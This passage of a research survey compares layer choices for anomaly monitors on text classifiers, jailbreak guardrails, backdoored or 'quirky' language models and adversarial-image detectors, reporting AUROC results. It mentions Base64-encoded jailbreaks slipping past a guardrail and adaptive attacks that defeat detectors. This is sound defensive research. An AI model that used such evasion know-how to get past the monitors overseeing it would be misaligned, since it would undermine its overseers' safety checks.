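Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, tested the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same structure as BERT but different pretraining. They used no class labels, so the models were general text encoders and not yet classifiers. In the first test, the normal texts were sentences from film reviews (the SST collection), and the anomalies came from four other collections, including newsgroup posts and image captions. In the second, harder test, the normal texts were requests to a digital assistant from the CLINC150 collection, which covers 150 purposes such as transferring money or asking for leave, and the anomalies were requests that fitted none of these.

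The first experiments used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, on the activations of a single layer. With BERT's class token, the last layer was best on film reviews, with an AUROC of 92.7%, compared with 76.4% at layer 6 and 62.6% at layer 2. On the assistant requests, layer 7 was best with 62.3%, but the last layer reached 61.5% and the scores in between showed no clear trend, which is weak evidence for any particular depth. The choice of token mattered more on film reviews, where layer 9 scored 85.5% with the class token and 50.7% with the mean over all tokens.

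To combine the layers, Xu, Ren and colleagues computed a squared Mahalanobis distance at each of the 12 layers, measured from the mean of all the normal texts instead of from class means. A support vector machine then learned a weight for each layer from normal texts alone. Lee and colleagues also used a weighted sum of distances, but they needed sample anomalies to set the weights.

| Monitor | Film reviews, BERT | Film reviews, RoBERTa | Requests, BERT | Requests, RoBERTa |
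|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 92.7% | 89.8% | 64.6% | 59.9% |
| Activations averaged over layers | 81.8% | 91.0% | 62.9% | 57.1% |
| Euclidean distances, all layers | 90.1% | 99.5% | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| Mahalanobis distances, all layers | 93.3% | 99.8% | 76.7% | 78.6% |

The paper reports gains over the best single layer of 7.1 points on film reviews and 14.0 on requests, but these figures compare RoBERTa with BERT. When both results come from the same model, the gain on film reviews is 0.6 points for BERT and 10.0 for RoBERTa, and the gain on requests is 12.1 for BERT and 18.7 for RoBERTa.

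Not all of this gain comes from using more layers. The single-layer monitors used raw activations, so the comparison changes both the number of layers and the kind of score. On the requests, Euclidean distances from all 12 layers did worse than the best single layer, which suggests that accounting for correlations contributed much of the improvement. The comparison doesn't include a Mahalanobis distance at one layer, which would have separated the two effects.

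The monitor that used one BERT layer classified the request "can you tell me how to solve simple algebraic equations with one variable" as normal, probably because many training requests begin with "can you tell me how to". The monitor that used all 12 distances flagged it. Both missed "what oil is best for chicken", which resembles the cooking questions in the training data.

### TRUSTED: averaged layers and statistical depth

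*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) presents TRUSTED, a monitor for fine-tuned classifiers. TRUSTED averages an input's activation vectors over all layers, which is possible because every layer of a transformer has the same width. It then measures how central this average is among the training examples of the predicted class. Statisticians call this centrality "depth", which is unrelated to a layer's depth in the network.

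To compute it, the monitor draws $K$ random directions and projects the training examples and the new input onto each of them. If $p_k(x)$ is the share of training examples that lie at or below the new input along direction $k$, the score is

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\{p_k(x),\;1-p_k(x)\}.$$

The score ranges from 0, for an input outside the training examples in every direction, to 0.5, for one in the middle of them in every direction. With two directions, an input that has 40% of the examples below it in one and 1% in the other scores (0.40 + 0.01)/2 = 0.205. The score needs no covariance matrix and doesn't assume that the examples follow a bell curve. But it uses only ranks, so an input just outside the training examples gets the same score as one far away.

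Colombo and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on four datasets: SST-2 and IMDB (both film reviews), 20 Newsgroups (posts by topic) and TREC (questions by type). The anomalies came from other datasets. These are the average AUROC values:

| Activations used | Mahalanobis distance | Statistical depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| All layers, joined into one long vector | 90.4% | 96.1% |
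| All layers, averaged | 81.2% | 97.0% |

MSP scored 89.7%. The depth score is slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer but much better on the averaged layers, so TRUSTED's advantage comes from combining the depth score with layer averaging.

Colombo and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis distance does worse with more layers because averaged activations don't follow a Gaussian distribution. The size of the joined vector is another likely problem. Twelve layers of 768 numbers give a covariance matrix with about 42 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few thousand training texts. Size can't explain the larger drop after averaging, because the averaged vector still has only 768 numbers.

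TRUSTED's lead also depended on the dataset and on how long the classifier had trained. It beat the last-layer Mahalanobis distance by 7.5 points on SST-2 but lost by 1.4 points on TREC. Training the classifiers past convergence made detection worse with nearly every method. The exception was the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, which overtook TRUSTED after 10,000 training steps.

### Scoring each layer first

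In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024) score an input at every layer and collect the scores in a list, which they call a trace. They then apply a second anomaly detector to the trace. This detector is fitted to the traces of the training examples, so it needs no sample anomalies. It can detect an unusual combination of scores even if each score is ordinary. Where the score depends on the class, the method builds one trace per class and keeps the least anomalous result.

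The study compared three scores for individual layers: the Mahalanobis distance, the statistical depth from TRUSTED, and the highest cosine similarity to any training example. The second detector could be any of these or a general method such as an isolation forest, which splits data at random and treats points that are easy to separate from the rest as anomalous. The benchmark covered more than 25 datasets in English, French, German and Spanish, with 2 to 150 classes, and about 180 pairings of a normal dataset with an anomalous one. The classifiers were versions of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa.

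| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Mean of the layer scores | Isolation forest on the trace | Statistical depth of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 92% | 74% | 94% | 81% |
| Cosine similarity | 92% | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| Statistical depth | 66% | 84% | 89% | 82% |

The best combination reached an average AUROC of 99%, but performance depended heavily on the second detector. Averaging the Mahalanobis distances over the layers lowered the AUROC by 18 points, in line with the drop Colombo and colleagues saw when they averaged the activations. The isolation forest was the safest choice because, on average, it improved on the last layer with all three scores.

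An average can still hide losses on particular datasets. An earlier version of the paper, *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023), gives results for German classifiers. With cosine similarity, the isolation forest raised the AUROC from 61% at the last layer to 99% for a tweet sentiment classifier. For a political stance classifier, it lowered the AUROC from 97% to 85%.

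The best layer varied with the anomalies even when the classifier stayed the same. Darrin and colleagues plotted the AUROC at each of the 12 layers of a classifier fine-tuned on SST-2, with four other datasets as anomalies. The curves differed considerably between datasets and between scores, and the last layer was rarely the best. An oracle that used the best layer for each test would therefore beat the usual monitors. The 99% combination did better than this oracle on average, which is possible because the oracle uses only one layer at a time.

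Nearly all the anomalies behind the 99% came from a different dataset than the normal texts, so they could differ in length, vocabulary and punctuation as well as topic. Such differences are probably easier to detect than a new class within the same dataset. The reference traces are another reason for caution about the 99%. As the paper defines the cosine score, each training example's closest match is itself, with a similarity of 1 at every layer. Excluding each example from its own comparison, or computing the reference traces on separate data, would avoid this.

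TRUSTED, which averages the activations and then computes statistical depth, did much worse on this benchmark, with an AUROC of 74% compared with 97.0% in the original tests. The larger number of classes may be part of the reason. CLINC150, for example, has only 100 training requests per class, which is a small sample for judging how central a new input is.

### BLOOD: how sharply one layer responds to another

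All of these monitors need training data to compare inputs with, but developers often download a classifier without the data behind it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for this situation called BLOOD, short for Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection. BLOOD needs only the network's weights and some normal inputs to set the threshold. It measures how much a slight change in a layer's input would change its output.

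Let $h_\ell$ be the class token's vector after layer $\ell$. The Jacobian $J_\ell$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $h_{\ell+1}$ with respect to $h_\ell$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. BLOOD's score is the sum of the squared entries:

$$\phi_\ell(x) = \lVert J_\ell \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1,i}}{\partial h_{\ell,j}}\right)^2.$$

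The map between the layers is smooth near this input when the value is small and gets sharper as the value grows. Sharper maps count as more anomalous.

For vectors of 768 numbers, the Jacobian has 589,824 entries, and computing it column by column takes 768 passes through the layer. Jelenić and colleagues estimate the sum without computing the matrix. They draw two random vectors, $v$ and $w$, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and calculate $(w^{\top}J_\ell v)^2$. Here $J_\ell v$ is the change in the output when the input moves in direction $v$, and multiplying by $w$ reduces this change to a single number. Averaging over $w$ gives the squared length of $J_\ell v$, because the products of different entries of $w$ cancel out. Averaging over $v$ then gives the sum of all squared entries for the same reason:

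$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^{\top}J_\ell v)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert J_\ell v\rVert^2\big] = \lVert J_\ell\rVert_F^2.$$

For example, if $J$ has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), its squared entries sum to 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6. Let the entries of $v$ and $w$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the two entries of $v$ have the same sign, $Jv$ is (2, 2) or (−2, −2), and its squared dot product with $w$ is 16 or 0, with an average of 8. If they have opposite signs, $Jv$ is (2, 0) or (−2, 0), and the squared dot product is always 4. The overall average is (8 + 4)/2 = 6, which equals the sum of the squared entries.

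The experiments used 50 pairs of vectors with normally distributed entries. The standard error of the resulting estimate is at least $\sqrt{2/50}$, or 20% of the true value, which can change the order of inputs with similar scores. As Jelenić and colleagues point out, using the squared length of $J_\ell v$, without $w$, is less noisy. It is the better choice when computing $J_\ell v$ takes little computation.

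### Why fine-tuning should smooth the map

Fine-tuning trains the network to give the same label to many differently worded texts. This is easier if small differences between those texts barely change the later layers' outputs, which means those layers have small derivatives. Jelenić and colleagues describe the process as learning a natural progression from one level of abstraction to the next. Reducing the derivatives for texts unlike the training data helps less with the training task, so they should stay about as large there as before fine-tuning.

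If this explanation is right, the effect should be strongest in the layers that fine-tuning changes most. Jelenić and colleagues measured how far each layer's vectors moved during fine-tuning in RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another 12-layer text model. The upper layers changed much more than the lower ones and also had a larger gap in smoothness between ID and OOD texts. In ELECTRA, the last layer changed most.

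Jelenić and colleagues also estimated the probability that the vectors of a random ID text had moved further than those of a random OOD text. For ELECTRA, this was between 77% and nearly 100% on all eight datasets, as expected. For RoBERTa, it was 67% to 91% on the four simpler datasets but only 34% to 56% on the four more complex ones. They think that RoBERTa needed larger changes to learn the complex tasks, and that these changes made the map sharper for OOD texts and smoother for ID texts.

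They tested two versions of BLOOD, one that averages the score over all the layers and one that uses only the last map. The anomalies were sentences from a large general collection of text. These are the AUROC values for four of the eight datasets:

| Classifier | Normal data | MSP | BLOOD, all layers | BLOOD, last map | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | SST (2 classes) | 71.7% | 50.6% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
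| RoBERTa | AG News (4 classes) | 73.6% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 82.6% |
| RoBERTa | BigPatent (9 classes) | 70.2% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 97.4% |
| RoBERTa | 20 Newsgroups (20 classes) | 77.5% | 83.5% | 72.0% | 90.7% |
| ELECTRA | SST | 73.8% | 74.4% | 78.1% | 78.9% |
| ELECTRA | AG News | 76.8% | 65.7% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| ELECTRA | BigPatent | 78.6% | 86.1% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| ELECTRA | 20 Newsgroups | 76.5% | 77.6% | 82.5% | 89.1% |

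With ELECTRA, the last map beat both the average over layers and the energy score on all eight datasets. With RoBERTa, it beat the average on five datasets and the energy score on only three. The last map is therefore a good choice for ELECTRA but unreliable for RoBERTa, and the builder can't tell which version is better without sample anomalies.

The Mahalanobis distance beat both versions of BLOOD in 15 of the 16 combinations of classifier and dataset. BLOOD is mainly useful when the training data are unavailable.

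A smaller test on images also fits the explanation. Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-100 and used photographs of house numbers as anomalies. The last map scored 89.1%, the average over layers scored 81.0%, and MSP scored 84.1%. In two ResNets they trained from scratch, the last map was no better than chance on the same anomalies, while the average over layers scored 87.1% and 79.8%. They attribute the difference to training from scratch, which changes the early layers more than fine-tuning does.

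### When BLOOD fails

BLOOD can lose much of its advantage when the task is simple. Jelenić and colleagues reduced BigPatent, a collection of patent summaries, from nine classes to two. With ELECTRA, BLOOD's AUROC for the last map fell from 96.7% to 71.7%, while MSP's rose from 78.6% to 93.2%. MSP improves because fewer normal texts are ambiguous, so low confidence is a clearer sign of an anomaly. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that BLOOD gets worse because the network doesn't need to sharpen the map for OOD texts when the task is easy. This explanation fits RoBERTa better than ELECTRA, which showed little sign of such sharpening even with nine classes. The two-class version also had only about a third of the training texts, which may have contributed to the drop. BLOOD's results hardly changed on another dataset when the number of film genres was cut from 15 to two.

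BLOOD also has difficulty detecting new classes within a familiar kind of text. When the classifier learned half of the 20 Newsgroups topics and the other half served as anomalies, BLOOD scored 61.6% with RoBERTa, compared with 69.5% for MSP. With ELECTRA, BLOOD scored 62.5% and MSP 63.2%.

BLOOD did better under covariate shift, with film reviews as the normal data and Yelp reviews of businesses as the anomalies. It scored 62.7% with RoBERTa and 59.4% with ELECTRA, compared with 54.3% and 43.0% for MSP. These scores are low, and it isn't clear that a monitor should flag the Yelp reviews, because both classifiers judged sentiment more accurately on them than on the film reviews. That accuracy also explains why MSP ranked the Yelp reviews as normal.

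### Classifiers built from language models

Many newer text classifiers start from a language model trained to generate text. One common use is a guardrail, which labels each user's prompt as safe or unsafe before it reaches a chatbot. Guardrails can fail on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a forbidden request. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guardrail, on 100 unsafe prompts. The guardrail caught 72% of them, but only 12% when the same prompts were encoded in Base64, which replaces text with a string of letters and digits.

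One guardrail is a small GPT-2 model with 12 layers, trained to separate safe from unsafe prompts. To detect unfamiliar prompts, a monitor averages the token vectors of the model's second-to-last layer and computes the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the closer of the two classes. In a test on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the monitor caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

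These results imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, although Yang, Fu and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1% of the training prompts. This is the usual risk when the same data are used to fit a monitor and set its threshold.

The test gives little evidence about which layer to choose, because it covers only one layer. The classifier's training also used more than 17,000 jailbreak prompts as outlier examples, so the monitor didn't have to learn to detect jailbreaks from normal data alone. All the ordinary training prompts were shorter than 100 characters, while several of the jailbreaks wrap the request in a long template. Length and format alone could have made many of the jailbreaks easy to detect.

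The guardrail then trains on the prompts it flags, and it needed a median of two small updates to reach its best defence against a new type of attack. In this simulation, however, it trained only on correctly flagged jailbreaks. A deployed version would also train on false alarms, which could lead it to block harmless prompts.

### "Quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, looked for anomalies in how a model reaches its answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, geography, sentiment and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names in an "Alice" group, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names in a "Bob" group. The researchers trained the monitors only on easy questions with four of the Alice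 names. They then tested whether the monitors could flag the Bob prompts among hard questions that used other names from both groups.

No monitor worked on every task. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 81.6% on Mistral and 74.1% on Llama. On every arithmetic task, at least one monitor scored above 97% for each model. On questions about city populations, the monitors averaged 90.9% on Mistral but 49.4% on Llama, which is no better than chance. Some failures occurred because Llama never learned the faulty rule on several tasks, so there was little to detect. But Llama did learn the rule for population and sentiment, and the monitors still did poorly on both.

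Using a different score on the same activations would probably not have helped much. On Mistral, results from the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed the training examples are around different points. Combining layers helped on some tasks. With the local outlier factor on Mistral, the average single layer scored 85.5% on addition, while all layers together scored 99.9%. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the average layer scored 52.2% and all layers together 51.3%. These comparisons use the average layer, so they don't show whether combining layers would beat using the best one.

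### Layer comparisons in recent language models

There is little evidence about the best layer for monitoring current language models, and the models in the available tests date from 2024. *SCOPE* (2026) comes closest to the earlier work on classifiers. It tests Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on three pairs of normal and OOD datasets, and chooses the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set. For a given pair, the best layer was at about the same relative position in all three model sizes, and it wasn't necessarily the last. Detection generally improved with size. If the position is this stable, a builder could find it on a small model and reuse it on a larger one from the same family, but they would still need sample anomalies to find it.

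*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, the best single layer for detecting them was in the final third for 10 of 14 combinations of task and attack. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the best layers for three backdoors on the same task were 3, 11 and 28.

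*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trains classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to recognize malicious prompts, then tests them on datasets absent from training. On one dataset, accuracy was 63.1% at layer 31 and 7.4% at layer 19. On another, layer 19 was slightly better, with 93.5% against 90.8% for layer 31. Accuracy also depended on which token's activations were used. On a third dataset, layer 31 scored 71.4% with the last token of the user's text and 29.1% with the final token of the whole prompt. These classifiers learned from labelled malicious prompts, so the best layer for them may not be the best for an anomaly score.

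### Where the text studies agree about depth

No study that compared layers found one that was best for every dataset. The last layer was clearly best for recognizing film reviews among other texts, but it had no such advantage on the assistant requests or in most of the SST-2 tests by Darrin and colleagues. Early layers weren't a reliable alternative. Late layers had the most consistent advantage in the results for BLOOD with ELECTRA, where fine-tuning had changed the last layer most, and in those for backdoors in Qwen2.5.

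The studies also agree that several layers together can reveal more than the last one, if the anomaly score suits the way they are combined. Learned weights, an isolation forest and statistical depth all improved detection, but plain averaging made the Mahalanobis distance perform much worse in two studies. Results for image classifiers are partly similar, since Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that averaging layers improved detection with CLIP but hardly changed it with supervised ViTs.

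Early layers may help more with text because of how researchers test detection. When the anomalies come from another dataset, these layers can pick up differences in vocabulary and style that a classifier's last layer has partly discarded. A new class within the same dataset offers fewer such clues, and there is less evidence that early layers help detect it. Xu, Ren and colleagues improved detection on the assistant requests by using 12 distances, but their networks weren't classifiers and part of the gain came from changing the score. For a fine-tuned classifier, the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer is a sensible first monitor. It averaged 92% to 94% on the two large benchmarks, and several more elaborate combinations did worse.

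## Which layers reveal adversarial inputs?

Attackers typically create an adversarial image by changing each pixel by only a few percent of its range, so the first activations should stay close to those of the unaltered image. But the penultimate features must be in the wrong class's region for the image to be misclassified, so the difference has to grow somewhere in between. OOD images can differ from the training data in the first layer, and they don't have to end up close to any class.

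A small change to the input can grow quickly if it lines up with the network's weights. Suppose a unit adds up the 768 numbers of one image patch, each with a weight of 1 or −1. If every number changes by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by 23. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and shift the sum by only about 0.8. This is why a network can classify an image correctly despite visible noise and still fail on an attack too small to see. The reasoning applies better to images than to text, because an attacker has to replace characters or whole words in text, so the first layer already receives a clear change.

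The detectors below are tested against several standard attacks. FGSM changes all the pixels in a single step that increases the classifier's error, and PGD does so in many small steps. CW searches for a very small change that alters the predicted label, and AutoAttack combines several methods. Patch attacks change a few patches strongly and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

### The "few large shifts" hypothesis

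Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, propose that most of the growth happens at a small number of layer transitions. To test this, they compare a clean image $x$ with an altered version $x'$. If $z_k$ stands for the $D_k$ activations of layer $k$, the difference at that layer and its growth to the next are

$$d_k = \frac{\lVert z_k(x') - z_k(x)\rVert^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon},$$

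where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $A_k$ is 10, the average squared difference per activation has grown about tenfold in one transition. To find out how much growth is ordinary, the researchers cropped, flipped or added noise to normal images. They then set a bound for each transition at three standard deviations above the mean growth.

They measured this growth in four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13), each with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the bound in at least one transition, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. The largest growth factor made up 70% of the sum of all the factors. The researchers divided each network into seven or eight transitions, so an even split would have given each factor 12% to 14%.

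The first result is good evidence that attacks cause unusual growth, but the 70% is harder to interpret. If one transition multiplies every difference by 10 and two others leave it unchanged, the factors are 10, 1 and 1, and the largest makes up 83% of their sum for any input. Yun and colleagues don't report the share for harmless changes, so some of the concentration may come from the network itself.

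The place where growth was most often largest depended on the network and the training data:

| Training data | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Final features to logits | Final features to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | Third to fourth stage | Fourth to fifth stage |
| ImageNet | Third to fourth stage | Input to first stage |

Networks most often amplify the change most strongly at a late transition, but the ImageNet VGG networks do so at the very start. A builder therefore can't assume that early layers are uninformative about attacks.

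### Scores that need no clean copy

A deployed monitor sees only one version of an image, so it can't compute $A_k$. Yun and colleagues replace it with two scores that they fit on normal images alone. For the first, the recovery test, they train small networks to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. If an attack changes the last layer in a way that no longer matches the earlier ones, the reconstruction should be poor. With $e_k$ for the squared error at layer $k$, $n$ for the number of reconstructed layers and $H$ for the entropy of the errors after a softmax, the score is

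$$\mathrm{RT} = (\log n - H)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k\Big).$$

The first factor is large when one layer has most of the error, and the second is large when the average error is high. Errors of (2, 2, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 5) have the same average, but the first set scores 0 because its errors are equal, while the second set scores 0.78.

The second score, the logit test, applies up to six slight transformations to the image and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the change in the intermediate activations. An attacked image often lies close to a class boundary, so its prediction can change a lot while its activations change little. The combined detector, RLT, converts both scores to a common scale using normal images, then squares and adds them.

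The recovery test's average AUROC on a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 was 96.4%. It fell to 95.4% without the factor that measures how concentrated the errors are in a few layers, and to 86.4% without the factor that measures their size. The detector therefore relies mainly on the size of the errors and very little on their concentration, so its success is weak support for the hypothesis that inspired it.

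RLT still detects fixed attacks well. Its AUROC on ImageNet with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, was 97.6% for FGSM, 99.99% for PGD and 91.2% for CW. Deep k-nearest neighbours, which also uses disagreement between layers, scored 89.2%, 78.0% and 68.9% on the same attacks.

Yun and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.99% for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but this result needs caution. In another test with the same network and the same limit on pixel changes, RLT caught 88.9% of AutoAttack images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and only 93.9% at a rate of 50%. Those detection rates imply an AUROC of no more than about 96%, so the two tests can't have used exactly the same set-up.

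RLT was also tested on one transformer, a ViT-B/16. It reconstructed the outputs of the first 11 blocks and the initial patch vectors from the output of block 12. Because a block's output is so large, it was divided into six parts, and each part was summarized before reconstruction. This took 80 small networks, with about a third as many parameters as the ViT. RLT worked less well here against FGSM and PGD, with AUROCs between 84.5% and 95.1%, but reached 99.99% against CW. The growth measurements didn't include the ViT, so it is unknown whether attacks cause a few large shifts in a transformer.

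### ViTGuard: comparing an image with its reconstruction

*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) approximates the missing clean copy by reconstructing the image. It hides a random half of the patches and fills them in with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to predict hidden patches from visible ones. Because this network was trained only on clean images, it tends to replace the attacker's changes with ordinary content. The detector then runs the input and its reconstruction through the classifier and compares their activations at one chosen block. For patch attacks, it repeats the process to replace the whole image, since a random half could miss the few altered patches.

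One version of ViTGuard measures the distance between the two class tokens. The other compares attention, using a method called attention rollout to estimate how much each patch has contributed to the class token so far. If $W_\ell$ is the attention matrix of block $\ell$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, the rollout is

$$\tilde A_\ell = \left(\tfrac12 W_\ell + \tfrac12 I\right)\tilde A_{\ell-1}.$$

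The detector measures how much the class token's row of $\tilde A_\ell$ differs between the original and the reconstruction.

The table compares ViTGuard with RLT on ViT-B/16. It also includes local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an older method that measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance and must be trained on adversarial examples. The LID figures are identical in both papers, which suggests their set-ups are close enough for a rough comparison.

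| Normal data and attack | LID | RLT | ViTGuard, attention | ViTGuard, class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 92.7% | 95.1% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.9% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 67.9% | 100.0% | 92.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 91.1% | 88.2% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 81.3% | 84.5% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100, CW | 74.4% | 100.0% | 96.9% | 99.6% |

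ViTGuard's class-token version is the most consistent, at 97.9% or higher in every row. However, the reconstruction takes 2.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.2 for the classifier.

Reconstruction alone doesn't explain the results. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, Sun, Nwodo and colleagues kept the same autoencoder but compared the classifier's output probabilities instead of its internal values. For PGD, this lowered the AUROC to about 90%, from 99.5% with attention and 99.99% with the class token. For CW, the output probabilities reached 94.6%, slightly above attention's 94.2% but below the class token's 98.9%.

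### How ViTGuard's layer is chosen

Sun, Nwodo and colleagues choose the block by running the attention version of ViTGuard on FGSM images from a validation set and taking the block with the highest AUROC. They use that block for both versions and all the other attacks. It was the last block for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the second for Tiny-ImageNet. Choosing the layer therefore requires some attacked images, even though the rest of the method uses only clean ones.

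FGSM is a poor basis for choosing which layer to monitor. In a comparison of all 12 blocks on Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM was about equally easy to detect at each one, so small differences determined which block was chosen. Detection of other attacks depended more on depth. Both versions of the detector generally detected CW better in shallow blocks, with the best result at block 2. For SGM, which the attacker develops on a ResNet and then uses against the ViT, the attention version did better in blocks 2 to 10 than in the others. For the patch attack Patch-Fool, the attention version scored close to 100% in every block except block 1.

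The class-token version did worse against Patch-Fool. It reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10 using the last block, but only 78.0% on Tiny-ImageNet using the second. The attack alters just four of the 196 patches, and after two blocks the class token may not yet contain much information from them. The datasets also differ, so depth may not be the only reason for the gap.

The results may not carry over to every ViT. The researchers trained only the classification head and left the 12 pretrained blocks unchanged, whereas full fine-tuning would alter the blocks, especially the late ones. The architecture also matters. On CaiT, which adds the class token only in its last layers, the attention version scored between 68.7% and 79.0% against four attacks, while the class-token version scored at least 90.1%. The class-token version is therefore the safer choice for an unfamiliar architecture.

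### Protego: learning from attacked images

In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) use a much simpler detector, a single linear layer trained to separate clean images from attacked ones. Its input is the last block's output for the token that the classifier uses for its prediction. They tested it on ImageNet with six attacks and three transformers: ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 (which uses larger patches) and DeiT-Tiny, a small ViT.

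| Classifier | Protego, lowest and highest AUROC | LID, lowest and highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% to 100% | 65.4% to 90.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 92.5% to 99.7% | 62.4% to 89.0% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 95.0% to 100% | 68.0% to 89.0% |

The paper's abstract gives a minimum of 95% for all six attacks, but two results on ViT-B/32 are lower, at 92.5% for BIM (closely related to PGD) and 93.1% for Patch-Fool.

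These figures suggest that a linear layer can detect attacked images from the final class token. Because Protego is trained on labelled attacks, they don't show that an ordinary anomaly monitor could do the same. Wu and colleagues state that the detector also works on unfamiliar attacks, but they give no results for attacks left out of its training. They also don't compare layers, so an earlier block might work as well or better.

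The paper's method for describing the features also wouldn't work in a deployed monitor. It isolates the attacker's changes by subtracting the activations of clean images from those of attacked ones, but a monitor never receives the clean version. The paper acknowledges that simple subtraction often isn't applicable.

### A standard Mahalanobis monitor

EleutherAI fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the activations of each layer of an image classifier and used it to detect adversarial images, without reconstruction or training on attacks. The AUROC was about 80% and varied by layer. On a second classifier, which had been trained to resist attacks, the same monitor did no better than chance.

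EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* describes adversarial images as relatively easy to detect with off-the-shelf techniques. This overstates an AUROC of 80% and doesn't apply to the robust classifier. EleutherAI calls the experiment exploratory. The update plots the scores by layer without identifying the best one, and gives neither the standard classifier's architecture nor the attack, so it is little help in choosing a layer for a transformer.

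Training against attacks may explain the failure on the robust classifier, because it teaches a network to react less to tiny changes and so leaves less unusual growth for a monitor to detect. EleutherAI also tried a score based on how much parts of the network contribute to the output, but on the robust classifier it was only slightly better than chance and differed little between layers. The group did not test whether any of its detectors would themselves withstand an attack.

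### The limits of fixed attacks

A monitor that does well against fixed attacks may do much worse against an attacker who knows about it. Yun and colleagues measured the difference with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, counting an attack as withstood if the classifier was still right or the RLT detector raised an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the classifier and detector together withstood 99.3% of ordinary PGD attacks, but only 21% to 23% of attacks by someone with full knowledge of the detector. Combining RLT with a classifier trained to resist attacks raised the second figure to about 93%, so the classifier provided much of the protection.

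ViTGuard did better in a similar test. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the informed attack succeeded on 24.3% of CIFAR-100 images and 11.6% of Tiny-ImageNet images, compared with 55.8% and 42.4% without the detector. The test covers only one such attack, and a stronger one could succeed more often. Wu and colleagues state that Protego can withstand informed attackers but report no test of this.

### Are these the same layers that reveal OOD inputs?

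For OOD images, the last layers of a ViT are usually a sensible place to start, and early layers tend to be weak when the monitor uses the final head. The choice is less consistent for attacks, where ViTGuard uses the last block on two datasets and the second block on another. The score may explain part of this contrast. ViTGuard compares two versions of the same image, so even a small difference in an early block can be informative. A monitor that measures distance from the training data has to separate that difference from ordinary variation between images, which may hide it until later layers amplify it.

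A detector built for attacks can also react to covariate shift. Yun and colleagues set RLT's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, then tested RLT on harmlessly altered ones. With a ResNet-110, it flagged 78.8% of pixelated images and 35.0% of images with Gaussian noise, but only about 5% of those with changed brightness or contrast. Resetting the threshold on images with the same alteration brought false alarms back to about 5%, but doing so can make attacks harder to catch. In a related analysis, a score that also uses the clean image caught 96% of attacks when its threshold was set on cropped images and 80% when it was set on noisy ones.

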